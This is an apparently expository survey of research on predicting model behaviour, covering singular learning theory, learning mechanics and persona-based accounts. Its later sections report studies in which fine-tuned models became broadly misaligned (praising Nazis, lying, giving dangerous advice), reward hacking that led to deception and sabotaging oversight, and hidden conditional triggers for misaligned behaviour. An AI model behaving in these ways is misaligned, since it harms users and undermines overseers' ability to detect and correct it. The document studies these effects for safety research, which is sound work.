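$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(\theta)\big] - L_n(\theta^*)\Big)$$

The average is over parameters drawn with probability proportional to

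$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the search avoids high loss, and $\gamma$ keeps the search close to $\theta^*$. Researchers draw these parameters by running gradient descent from $\theta^*$ and adding random noise at every step. The noise pushes the parameters away from $\theta^*$, and the gradient pulls them back wherever the loss rises. If the parameters can move in many directions without raising the loss much, the average loss stays low and so does the estimate.

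The one-parameter examples show why this works. With $\gamma$ set to zero, the average of $n\beta\theta^2$ is exactly 1/2 and the average of $n\beta\theta^4$ is exactly 1/4, matching the LLCs of the two losses. Multiplying either loss by 100 changes neither average, so the LLC does not measure how steep the valley is.

### Stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

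| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use word order and learned common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. After "the cat … the", for example, it predicts "cat". It relies on the previous-token heads from the stage before, so it makes sense that those form first.

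Their second model, with about 50,000 parameters, is more relevant to behaviour outside training conditions. It learned to predict numbers from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it continued to improve on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. The ordinary test loss showed only the improvement. Over the same period, the model's LLC fell sharply and many weights in its last normalisation layer (a component that rescales activations) went to zero. The fall in the LLC was a sign that the network was changing, but the researchers still had to test unusual inputs to find out that it had become worse at handling them.

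This is an advantage over the progress measures for modular addition, which Nanda and colleagues could define only after reverse-engineering the network. But the LLC probably detects only large changes, and it doesn't show what they are. Hoogland and colleagues also looked for changes after they had drawn the boundaries, and they did not establish that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure. The journal version dropped the word "Drives" from its title, and the new title better fits what they showed.

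Wang and colleagues later estimated the LLC for separate parts of a network and on separate kinds of data. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' summary of the two studies, small language models learn pairs of tokens first, then longer phrases, and then structures such as induction and the matching of nested brackets.

### A general method that gives way to memory

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off between loss and complexity more directly in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs $(x, y)$ and used one hidden list $t$ of eight numbers, chosen from a fixed set of $M$ lists. Each $y$ was $t \cdot x$ plus some noise, and the network had to predict it from its $x$ and the earlier pairs.

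A network can do this task by memorising the $M$ lists and working out which of them best fit the pairs so far, or by using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates $t$ from the pairs alone. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution whenever $M$ is finite, but only ridge regression works on lists that weren't in training.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers with values of $M$ from 1 to 32,768, and one with an unlimited supply of lists. Up to $M = 128$, the finished networks behaved as if they had memorised the lists. From $M = 362$, they behaved like ridge regression. Networks with $M$ between 16 and 128 approached ridge regression early in training, then moved away from it towards memorising. Their loss on new lists fell and then rose again, so they generalised better partway through training than at the end.

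Singular learning theory predicts this order if ridge regression is the simpler and less accurate solution. Networks have more to memorise when $M$ is larger, and the estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with $M$. It passed the LLC of ridge regression near the value of $M$ where the detour began. The gap in loss between the two methods also shrank as $M$ grew, as the researchers expected.

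The results did not fully match the theory. The LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising above $M = 32$, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. The theory also implies that networks should eventually memorise for any finite $M$, but those with the largest sets kept using ridge regression. The researchers suggest that these networks may have been too small or trained too briefly, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning here. Their analysis did not distinguish between these explanations.

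The simpler solution generalised well in this experiment, whereas the simple rule in CoinRun was the wrong one. The LLC may help predict which solution training will reach, but someone still has to work out whether that solution is good.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the theory in reverse, asking which training data would produce a structure they had chosen beforehand. Both work at Timaeus, the organisation behind much of this research.

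They rely on susceptibilities, which measure how some property of a network's structure would respond to a slight change in the data. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\varphi_C$ be the rise in overall loss when only the parameters in $C$ vary. The susceptibility of $C$ to an example $(x, y)$ is

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\varphi_C(\theta),\; \ell_{xy}(\theta) - L(\theta)\big)$$

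where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that example and $L$ is the average loss. Researchers estimate the covariance from parameters sampled near the trained ones, as they do for the LLC. Suppose that changes to $C$ which raise the average loss raise the loss on this example even more. Extra copies of the example would then discourage those changes, which makes $\chi$ negative.

If $\chi$ now stands for a whole table of these numbers, a small change $dh$ in the data changes the structural measurements by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. To achieve a desired change $d\mu$, a developer solves this equation backwards for $dh$. For example, suppose that one unit of example A raises the complexity of solution 1 by 3 and that of solution 2 by 1, while one unit of example B raises them by 1 and 2. To raise the complexity of solution 1 by 5 and leave solution 2 alone, the developer needs

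$$3a + b = 5, \qquad a + 2b = 0$$

The answer is $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, so the developer adds two units of A and removes one of B. When there are many more kinds of example than measurements, many answers are possible, and the method uses the smallest change that works.

Wang and Murfet first used this on the induction circuit of the 3-million-parameter model. They picked out the tokens most closely tied to the circuit and multiplied their weight in training by 0, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Higher weights made them form earlier, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Removing the tokens also changed how the model responded to numbers and word endings. A network that gets no training on repeating phrases would probably not learn to repeat them, so the result at weight 0 is not a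 demanding test on its own.

Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets is more informative because the training data don't determine which rule the network learns. A small transformer had to accept correctly nested sequences, such as "(())", and reject others. The training data left out sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not nested, so the network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. They used the omitted sequences as an out-of-distribution test, on which a network that checks nesting should score 1 and one that counts should score 0.

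The researchers trained 100 networks on the original data. Most learned to count, and the average score was 0.310. They then measured susceptibilities in networks that followed each rule, to find the examples that affected the complexity of one rule more than the other. Nested sequences with two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))", made the nesting rule more complex. When the researchers added many of these to the training data, all 100 new networks learned to count, and the average score fell to 0.004. Adding sequences with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised the average to 0.497.

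Wang and Murfet changed which rule the networks learned by adding only sequences on which both rules give the same answer. In CoinRun, by contrast, the researchers had corrected the agent by adding levels in which the two rules led to different behavior. A method that works without such examples would be valuable where developers cannot produce them, as with questions that no evaluator can check.

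However, one of the theory's predictions was wrong. Wang and Murfet intended the almost-equal sequences to raise the LLC of the counting networks. Instead, the LLC fell for both kinds of network, and it fell further for those that checked nesting. This still favoured nesting, but not in the way they had planned. They suggest that the equation holds only for very small changes in the data, and theirs were large.

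Wang and Murfet also needed examples of both kinds of network, which they identified by the networks' scores on the omitted sequences. To do the same for CoinRun, a developer would need one agent that seeks the coin and another that runs right, and would have to know to compare these two rules. The developer must also decide which structures are desirable. Wang and Murfet suggest, for example, requiring that no component respond to deceptive patterns in the data, but a model that cannot recognise deception would be poor at warning people about it.

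### Learning mechanics

Singular learning theory is one part of a wider search for mathematical laws of training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the emerging theory "learning mechanics". They think it will resemble the branches of physics that predict a system's overall behaviour without following every particle, and they cite five bodies of evidence that such a theory is possible.

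Researchers can exactly solve the equations that describe training in some simplified networks. Other networks are easier to analyse if researchers treat them as infinitely wide. How the starting weights scale with width determines whether the internal features of such a network barely change during training or adapt to the data.

Deep learning also has simple empirical laws, and scaling laws are the best known. Another concerns sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss around the current parameters. When training uses the whole dataset at every step, with step size $\eta$, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. In a simple valley with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1 - \eta h$. If $h$ is above $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In real networks, this motion tends to push the parameters towards flatter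 regions.

Theory has also helped separate the effects of different training settings. Developers can now choose a step size on a small network and use it on a much wider one, provided they scale the other settings correctly. Finally, Simon and colleagues point to results that recur across systems. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that the generators share an inductive bias.

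Deep linear networks are the clearest example of a solvable case. They have several layers but no nonlinear functions, so they can compute only a matrix multiplication of their input. Under suitable starting conditions, training splits into separate problems, one for each component of the relation between inputs and outputs. Let $s$ be the strength of a component in the data, and let a two-layer network represent it as a product $a = uv$ of one number from each layer. With a loss of $\tfrac12(s - uv)^2$ and very small steps, training follows

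$$\frac{du}{dt} = v(s-uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u(s-uv)$$

If $u$ and $v$ start equal, they stay equal, and

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

When $a$ is close to zero, it grows slowly because its own size limits its growth. It then rises quickly and levels off at $s$. If it starts at a small value $a_0$, it reaches half of $s$ at time

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\log\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

Starting from $a_0 = 0.001$, a component of strength 4 reaches half its final value at about $t = 1.0$, one of strength 1 at about 3.5, and one of strength 0.25 at about 11. At $t = 2$, the network has almost completely learned the first component but only 5% of the second. A network with a single layer would follow $da/dt = s - a$ instead, and all three components would reach half their final values at the same time, $t = \log 2 \approx 0.7$. The separate stages come from depth, even though both networks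 can represent the same functions.

This theory uses the data and the starting weights to predict what a network will learn first, without anyone examining the trained network. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. If language models do the same, they would learn a common rule such as "be informative" before a rarer exception such as "unless it does harm". But this extrapolates from the networks the theory describes, which cannot represent an exception.

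Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They do not expect learning mechanics to replace interpretability. Learning mechanics could test what interpretability researchers often assume, such as that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, and explain why circuits form. Interpretability would in turn supply phenomena for learning mechanics to explain, as it did with induction heads.

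Simon and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of this kind is too low-level to deal with meaning by itself. It mostly describes average behaviour, whereas a safety case often depends on rare behaviour. Even for averages, no theory can yet reliably predict from the data and the network how fast the loss will fall with scale. Another open problem they list is whether networks minimise any particular kind of complexity. The local learning coefficient (LLC) from singular learning theory is a proposed answer, but they evidently do not regard the question as settled.

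### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The calculation with 19,800 examples applies to a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible set of parameters at once. Gradient descent moves from one set of parameters to the next and can miss a better solution that is far away. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that, as training continues, gradient descent tends toward roughly the solutions to which a Bayesian learner would give the most weight as its data increases. No formula converts training steps into numbers of examples, so the theory can predict the order in which solutions appear but not when one will replace another.

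The hypothesis has some direct support. Chen and colleagues found that in very small autoencoders, Bayesian learning and gradient descent both switched abruptly between ways of encoding the data, and that the estimated LLC changed at these switches. Wang and Murfet also cite a 2021 study by Mingard and colleagues as evidence that the two methods favour similar solutions. The bracket networks and the detour towards ridge regression both fit the broad pattern the theory predicts.

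But the theory does not explain everything researchers have observed. In its standard account, learning moves from simple solutions to complex ones, whereas the LLC fell during one stage of training in Hoogland and colleagues' language model and two stages in their regression model. Grokking also ends in a simpler solution than it began with. Hoogland and colleagues reply that a network can lower its free energy by becoming simpler while its loss stays the same, though they say they cannot yet fully explain these stages. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the smaller terms in Watanabe's formula could account for grokking. Both answers are reasonable, but a theory that allows complexity to rise or fall makes weaker predictions unless researchers can also use it to predict which will happen.

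### Larger models

LLC estimates are harder to trust in large networks because nobody can calculate the true value there. The definition also assumes that the parameters are at a local minimum of the loss, which a network usually hasn't reached during training. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by keeping the search close to the current parameters, and they cite tests by Lau and colleagues in which the estimator recovered the correct value for a nearby minimum. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, and it depends on settings that researchers must tune. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet took small steps because larger ones easily made the search unstable, and they drew 5,000 samples per run. Their language-model estimates used 300 samples per run, in a space with 3 million dimensions.

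These measurements also take a lot of computation. Computing susceptibilities for one snapshot of the small language model took about three times as much as training it, and finding the weights for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows with the square of a model's size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed number of components grows in proportion to it. By that reasoning, measuring one snapshot of a model a thousand times larger would take about 0.3% of the computation used in training. They report that Urdshals and colleagues have already estimated LLCs for models with billions of parameters.

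Choosing the data still requires measurements on a large share of the training examples. To reduce this work, Wang and Murfet propose training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or adjusting the data only during short, critical periods. They have not yet tried either on a large model.

Some critics doubt that anyone could understand the whole chain from data to behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but point out that the inside of a star once seemed equally inaccessible. They also think larger networks may be easier to understand, because extra capacity may let them settle on simpler structures. A related complaint is that decades of work have failed to produce a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that most sciences took that long, and that researchers can now record every weight and activation during training.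 They also argue that a theory can be useful before it covers a whole language model, just as the rules for choosing step sizes are already useful.

### When the model shapes its own data

Reinforcement learning is a more fundamental problem for this approach. Watanabe's formula assumes that examples come independently from a fixed source. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions produce its examples, so each change to its parameters also changes the data it learns from next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this a further challenge, and expect reinforcement learning to matter far more in future training than it did when developers used it mainly for final adjustments.

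It also limits what developers can do by choosing data. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet could add any sequence, but an agent that never turns left collects no examples of what lies to the left, so a developer cannot give those examples more weight. The developer can change the environments or the rewards instead, but the equation for susceptibilities would then have to include how the agent's behaviour responds.

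Proponents have begun to extend the theory to reinforcement learning. Wang and Murfet describe a 2026 paper by Elliott and colleagues that replaces loss with regret (the reward an agent misses by not acting in the best way). As with loss, a Bayesian learner can prefer a simple policy with higher regret to a complex one with lower regret. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching cheese that is usually in a corner, the learner may prefer "go to the corner" because it is simpler, even though it sometimes fails. Wang and Murfet hypothesize that models may come to prefer long or flattering answers for the same reason.

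They hope eventually to adjust the data throughout training, as structure forms. This approach would suit an agent whose data keep changing, but so far they have tested only changes made at the start of training, on networks that learned from fixed datasets.

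## The case for predicting behaviour from learned character and motives

Neither singular learning theory nor learning mechanics can yet predict whether a model will be honest. Other researchers think behaviour is best predicted from a system's goals and personality, because one goal or trait affects what the system does in many situations. Someone who knows that a builder cuts corners can predict problems with both the roof and the drains without knowing how the builder's brain works. In CoinRun, knowing that the agent moved right was enough to predict what it would do in most new levels.

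For a language model, the most useful variable of this kind may be a persona, a coherent character that the model can enact and that shapes many of its answers. The main evidence that personas matter comes from fine-tuning experiments in which a narrow change in the data had broad effects.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026.

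They also trained models on two control datasets. One had the same requests with secure answers. The other had the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The effect therefore depended on giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it, and the code alone was not enough to cause it.

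Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking a model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and having another language model grade the answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used this method on four open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and sampled 30 answers to every question. Between 16.7% and 35.0% of the answers were misaligned. When they fine-tuned the models on good advice from the same fields instead, the rate was never above 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

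In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. It also occurred in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the effect cannot simply be the result of fine-tuning erasing that training. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. It became misaligned in many of the fields they tried, even though a reward is a single number with far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it.

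If so, different kinds of bad data should push a model in a similar direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports data. They gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts from other domains, respectively. The paper also measured the probability each model assigned to certain misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The medical model had generated all of these answers, but fine-tuning on finance or sports raised the relative probability of the misaligned answer in nine out of ten validation pairs, as medical fine-tuning did. Ten pairs is a small sample, and similar changes in behaviour could come from different mechanisms.

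### Misalignment from reward hacking

Reward hacking is a more realistic cause of emergent misalignment than training on deliberately bad advice, which developers would not normally do. A model reward hacks when it earns a high reward by exploiting a fault in the scoring, for example by passing a weak test of its code without solving the problem. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking had led to broader misalignment in reinforcement learning of the kind Anthropic uses for its products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later training on human preferences left one model misaligned only in certain contexts.

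Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived and hallucinated more and sabotaged oversight more often. Reward hacking may therefore affect models differently, and the standard questions can fail to detect some of the effects.

MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation prompting to greatly reduce the problem. In this method, developers change the training prompts to present the unwanted behaviour as acceptable, for instance by telling the model that exploiting the scoring is allowed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concluded that training on synthetic documents could not provide the same protection. It compared the two methods using only four or five training runs per condition, but the difference was as statistically clear as so few runs allow ($p = 0.008$).

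### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn to write insecure code but behave normally otherwise, or it could learn to be malicious, since both fit the training data. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), drawing on 2025 work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, argues that fine-tuning moves the model towards an "evil" persona because this is the more efficient solution.

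The simplest kind of fine-tuning shows what efficiency could mean here. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment while changing just one of a model's weight matrices, $W$, by a so-called rank-one update:

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

For an input $x$ to that layer, the output changes by $b\,(a \cdot x)$, where $b$ sets the direction of the change and $a \cdot x$ sets its size. If pretraining has produced a direction for malicious characters, fine-tuning can point $b$ along it. To keep the change narrow, fine-tuning must also find an $a$ for which $a \cdot x$ is large on coding requests and close to zero on everything else. When the training data contain only coding requests, training does not reward this extra precision. Singular learning theory also suggests that training would favour the broad solution if it is simpler.

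In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs in which the model fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with the efficiency argument, though other changes to the training might have succeeded.

### Finding persona directions

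The efficiency argument assumes that a direction for the persona exists before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 work on persona vectors *Where is the Mind?* describes, looked for such directions by prompting a model to display a trait and then prompting it to suppress the trait. If $\bar{x}_{+}$ and $\bar{x}_{-}$ are the average activations in the two cases, the persona vector is

$$v = \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}$$

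Researchers can steer with $v$ to strengthen or weaken the trait, as Anthropic did when it steered Claude to suppress its recognition of tests. Steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as one would expect if the model determines its character before it computes the details of an answer.

Wang and colleagues used a method that doesn't require choosing a trait in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data. To find which features caused misalignment, they steered the model with each of the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play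 a role. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and turning it down in misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

After reinforcement learning rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, its chain of thought sometimes included a name for its new character, a "bad boy" persona. Before that training, it had often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

Vetter and colleagues replicated the steering results in their four models. Steering with the strongest feature they found raised misalignment to 62% in a model fine-tuned on good advice, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice produced at most 35%. Turning features down lowered the rate in some misaligned models to about 1%. Features chosen at random almost never caused coherent misalignment, but only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as plausible causes caused any. How much a feature's activity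 rose during fine-tuning also did not predict how strongly it could cause misalignment. Researchers therefore still need steering to find out which features cause it.

These directions seem to come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from early in pretraining and found that they could still steer the fully trained model. Later training appears to adjust how strongly a persona shows rather than create it from scratch.

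### Forecasting the effect of a training set

If fine-tuning moves a model along directions that already exist, a developer could in principle estimate the movement beforehand. Let $\bar{x}_D$ be the model's average activation on the answers in a proposed training set, and $\bar{x}_0$ its average activation on its own answers to the same questions. The quantity

$$\frac{v \cdot (\bar{x}_D - \bar{x}_0)}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

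measures how much more of the trait the training answers contain than the model's own answers. For example, if $v = (3, 4)$ and the averages differ by $(2, 1)$, the result is $(6 + 4)/5 = 2$. A large positive value for an "evil" vector would be a reason to inspect the data before training on it. *Where is the Mind?* reports that persona vectors do predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces.

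Researchers can also forecast a model's behaviour on individual questions. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning and found that these activations could predict how aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards. Since emergent misalignment affects some questions much more than others, such a forecast could show where to test most carefully.

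The toxic persona feature gives a later warning, because Wang and colleagues measured it in models they had already fine-tuned. They mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. When only 5% was bad, the feature was already clearly more active, although the model still scored 0% on their test of misalignment. The test detected misalignment only when the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. This is an advantage over testing alone, but the researchers had chosen the feature because it caused a kind of misalignment they knew about.

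A forecast based on features could go wrong. In one experiment, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, despite the strong activations, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. A story about a villain may teach a model about villains without changing how it answers users. The form of the training data evidently matters as well as its subject, and a persona vector may not capture differences in form.

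### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general explanation of these results in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires some understanding of the people in it. Later training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, so its traits largely determine how the system behaves.

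The account gives a rule for predicting what a training example will do: ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Bayes' rule expresses the idea. If $c$ is a character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the answer in the training data, then

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose there are only two candidate characters, a helpful one with a probability of 99% and a malicious one with a probability of 1%. When a user asks for ordinary code, the helpful character writes insecure code 2% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. One insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 25, which raises its probability from 1% to 20%. A second raises it to 86%. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would supply it equally often, so the probability of malice stays at 1%. This explains why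 Betley and colleagues' second control had so little effect, and why inoculation prompting works. The numbers are only illustrative, because gradient descent does not do this calculation exactly.

The same rule covers results that don't involve malice. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Another model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but not on any examples of Pangolin's answers. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Marks and colleagues also point to Claude's references to "our ancestors", which make sense if the Assistant is built partly from human characters.

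Most of this evidence was already public when the account was proposed, so it is better evidence that the account can explain surprising results than that it can predict them. It is also easy to find a character that fits a result after seeing it. Before the experiment, one could equally have expected a model trained on insecure code to learn the character of a careless programmer, who would be no more likely than anyone else to praise Nazis. To test the account, researchers would have to write down the expected character before training begins.

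Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. On one view, the underlying model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. On another, it has its own aims and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. If the second view were right, a developer who knew the Assistant's character perfectly could still mispredict the model's behaviour in the cases that mattered most.

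### Goals in a maze

Proponents of Developmental Cognitive Interpretability try to turn goal-based explanations into numerical predictions. They model a system's goals as a few hidden variables and try to predict how training changes them. In the first experiment, reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young trained small agents in mazes, rewarding each one for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained many of the agents a second time with a different goal.

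For the test, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Four colours and six shapes gave 24 possible objects and $24 \times 23 / 2 = 276$ pairs. One colour and two shapes had never served as goals in training. Each agent attempted every pair 100 times. Nothing in training had specified how the agents should choose between two such objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

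They turned out to be fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ and assumed Boltzmann choice, in which an agent usually takes the object with the higher score but sometimes takes the other:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

If $A$, $B$ and $C$ have scores of 3, 2 and 0, the agent takes $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ over $C$ 88% of the time. The scores also imply that it takes $A$ over $C$ 95% of the time, even if nobody has tested that pair. Brown and Young fitted 24 scores, one per object, to three-quarters of an agent's 276 pairs, then used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

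### From training sequence to goals

Those scores still came from watching the same agent make other choices. To predict them from training alone, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradient. It describes an object by a list $\phi$ of ten numbers, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. An agent's goals are another list of ten numbers, $w$, and the value of an object is

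$$V = \phi \cdot S w$$

The table $S$ is the same for every agent. It represents how quickly agents come to value each feature, and how much valuing one feature affects the value they place on others.

The method then simulates training on $w$ instead of on the network's 4.8 million parameters. At each step, it changes $w$ so as to increase

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of taking the goal object rather than nothing, and $h(p)$ is the entropy, which is highest when the choice is a coin toss. The entropy term keeps $p$ from reaching 1. Without other objects in the maze, the simulated training stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The researchers fitted $S$, $\tau$ and a starting value to the choices of many agents. Their fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, so the goal ends up with a value of about 1.43.

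Training on one goal $g$ also changes the value of every other object. If all values start at zero, which is a slight simplification, object $o$ ends up with the value

$$V_o = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi_o \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}$$

The fraction measures how similar the object is to the goal from the agent's point of view. For an agent trained on red crosses, the fraction based on the published numbers is 0.63 for a blue cross and 0.29 for a red diamond. These fractions give values of 0.90 and 0.42, which predict that the agent will choose the blue cross over the red diamond about 62% of the time. Shape matters more than colour in this prediction, as it generally did in the experiment.

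Suppose the same agent then trains on black rings. The value of the black ring rises to 1.43, but the value of the red cross falls only to about 1.29, because the two objects have little in common. The method predicts that the agent will still take the red cross over the black ring about 46% of the time. Brown and Young found that goals from the first stage often did persist after the second. A developer who looked only at the latest stage of training would miss these earlier goals.

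The test of the method used training sequences that had been left out when fitting it. The error measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, with zero for a perfect match.

| Test | Latent policy gradient | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted and tested on all sequences | 0.151 | 0.368 |
| A quarter of sequences held out | 0.153 | 0.368 |
| Fitted on one-stage training, tested on two-stage | 0.185 | 0.378 |
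| Fitted without distracting objects, tested with them | 0.154 | 0.366 |

When fitted to all the data, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that were not near-ties. Holding out some sequences hardly raised the error, so the accuracy on those was probably similar. The one-stage result is the most impressive, because the method predicted the effect of a kind of training it had not been fitted to.

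The experiment shows less about the effect of training order than the word "developmental" suggests. A version of the method that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.155 on held-out sequences, almost as low as the full method's, though the gap widened when the researchers fitted only on one-stage training. Knowing about both stages mattered much more, since a version that used only the last stage had an error of 0.207.

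### Behaviour that depends on context

A system's behaviour is harder to predict from its character when that character changes with its circumstances. Even maze agents can have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied an agent that went to a piece of cheese in some mazes and in others to the top-right corner, where the cheese had usually been in training. A single score for each destination would not have captured how the agent's choice varied with the maze. Three features of the maze predicted that choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

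Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect in language models and call it conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings. Even 5% insecure code caused some misalignment under this prompt. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise at the same proportion in models that passed their test. The feature may have been responding to a conditional persona that the test could not reveal, although the two groups used different mixtures and neither checked this.

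The mixture results fit the efficiency argument well. A model that behaves maliciously everywhere fits the data badly once they include ordinary conversations, so training favours the narrower rule. But the narrower rule may be harder to detect. Wang and colleagues reduced a model's misalignment to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. After Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on 10,000 benign examples, the coding prompt still made misaligned answers about ten times as frequent, though only 0.41% of answers with the prompt were misaligned.

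Inoculation prompting also left triggers for misaligned behaviour. GPT-4.1 models trained on Betley and colleagues' control data, in which users asked for insecure code for legitimate purposes, seemed aligned on the standard questions. When a similar note about preparing a class was added to the questions, 7.1% of the models' answers were misaligned. The persona selection model predicts that a legitimate request removes the evidence of malice, but this result suggests that the request removes only some of that evidence.

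Another experiment is harder to reconcile with predictions from character. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without that prompt, but did so almost every time with it. They also often did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The trigger was partly the wording, so someone reasoning only from the meaning of the instructions would have predicted the opposite. The effect of some prompts also varied widely between models that differed only in their random seed, from 0% to 90% in one case, so knowing the training data would not have been enough to predict it.

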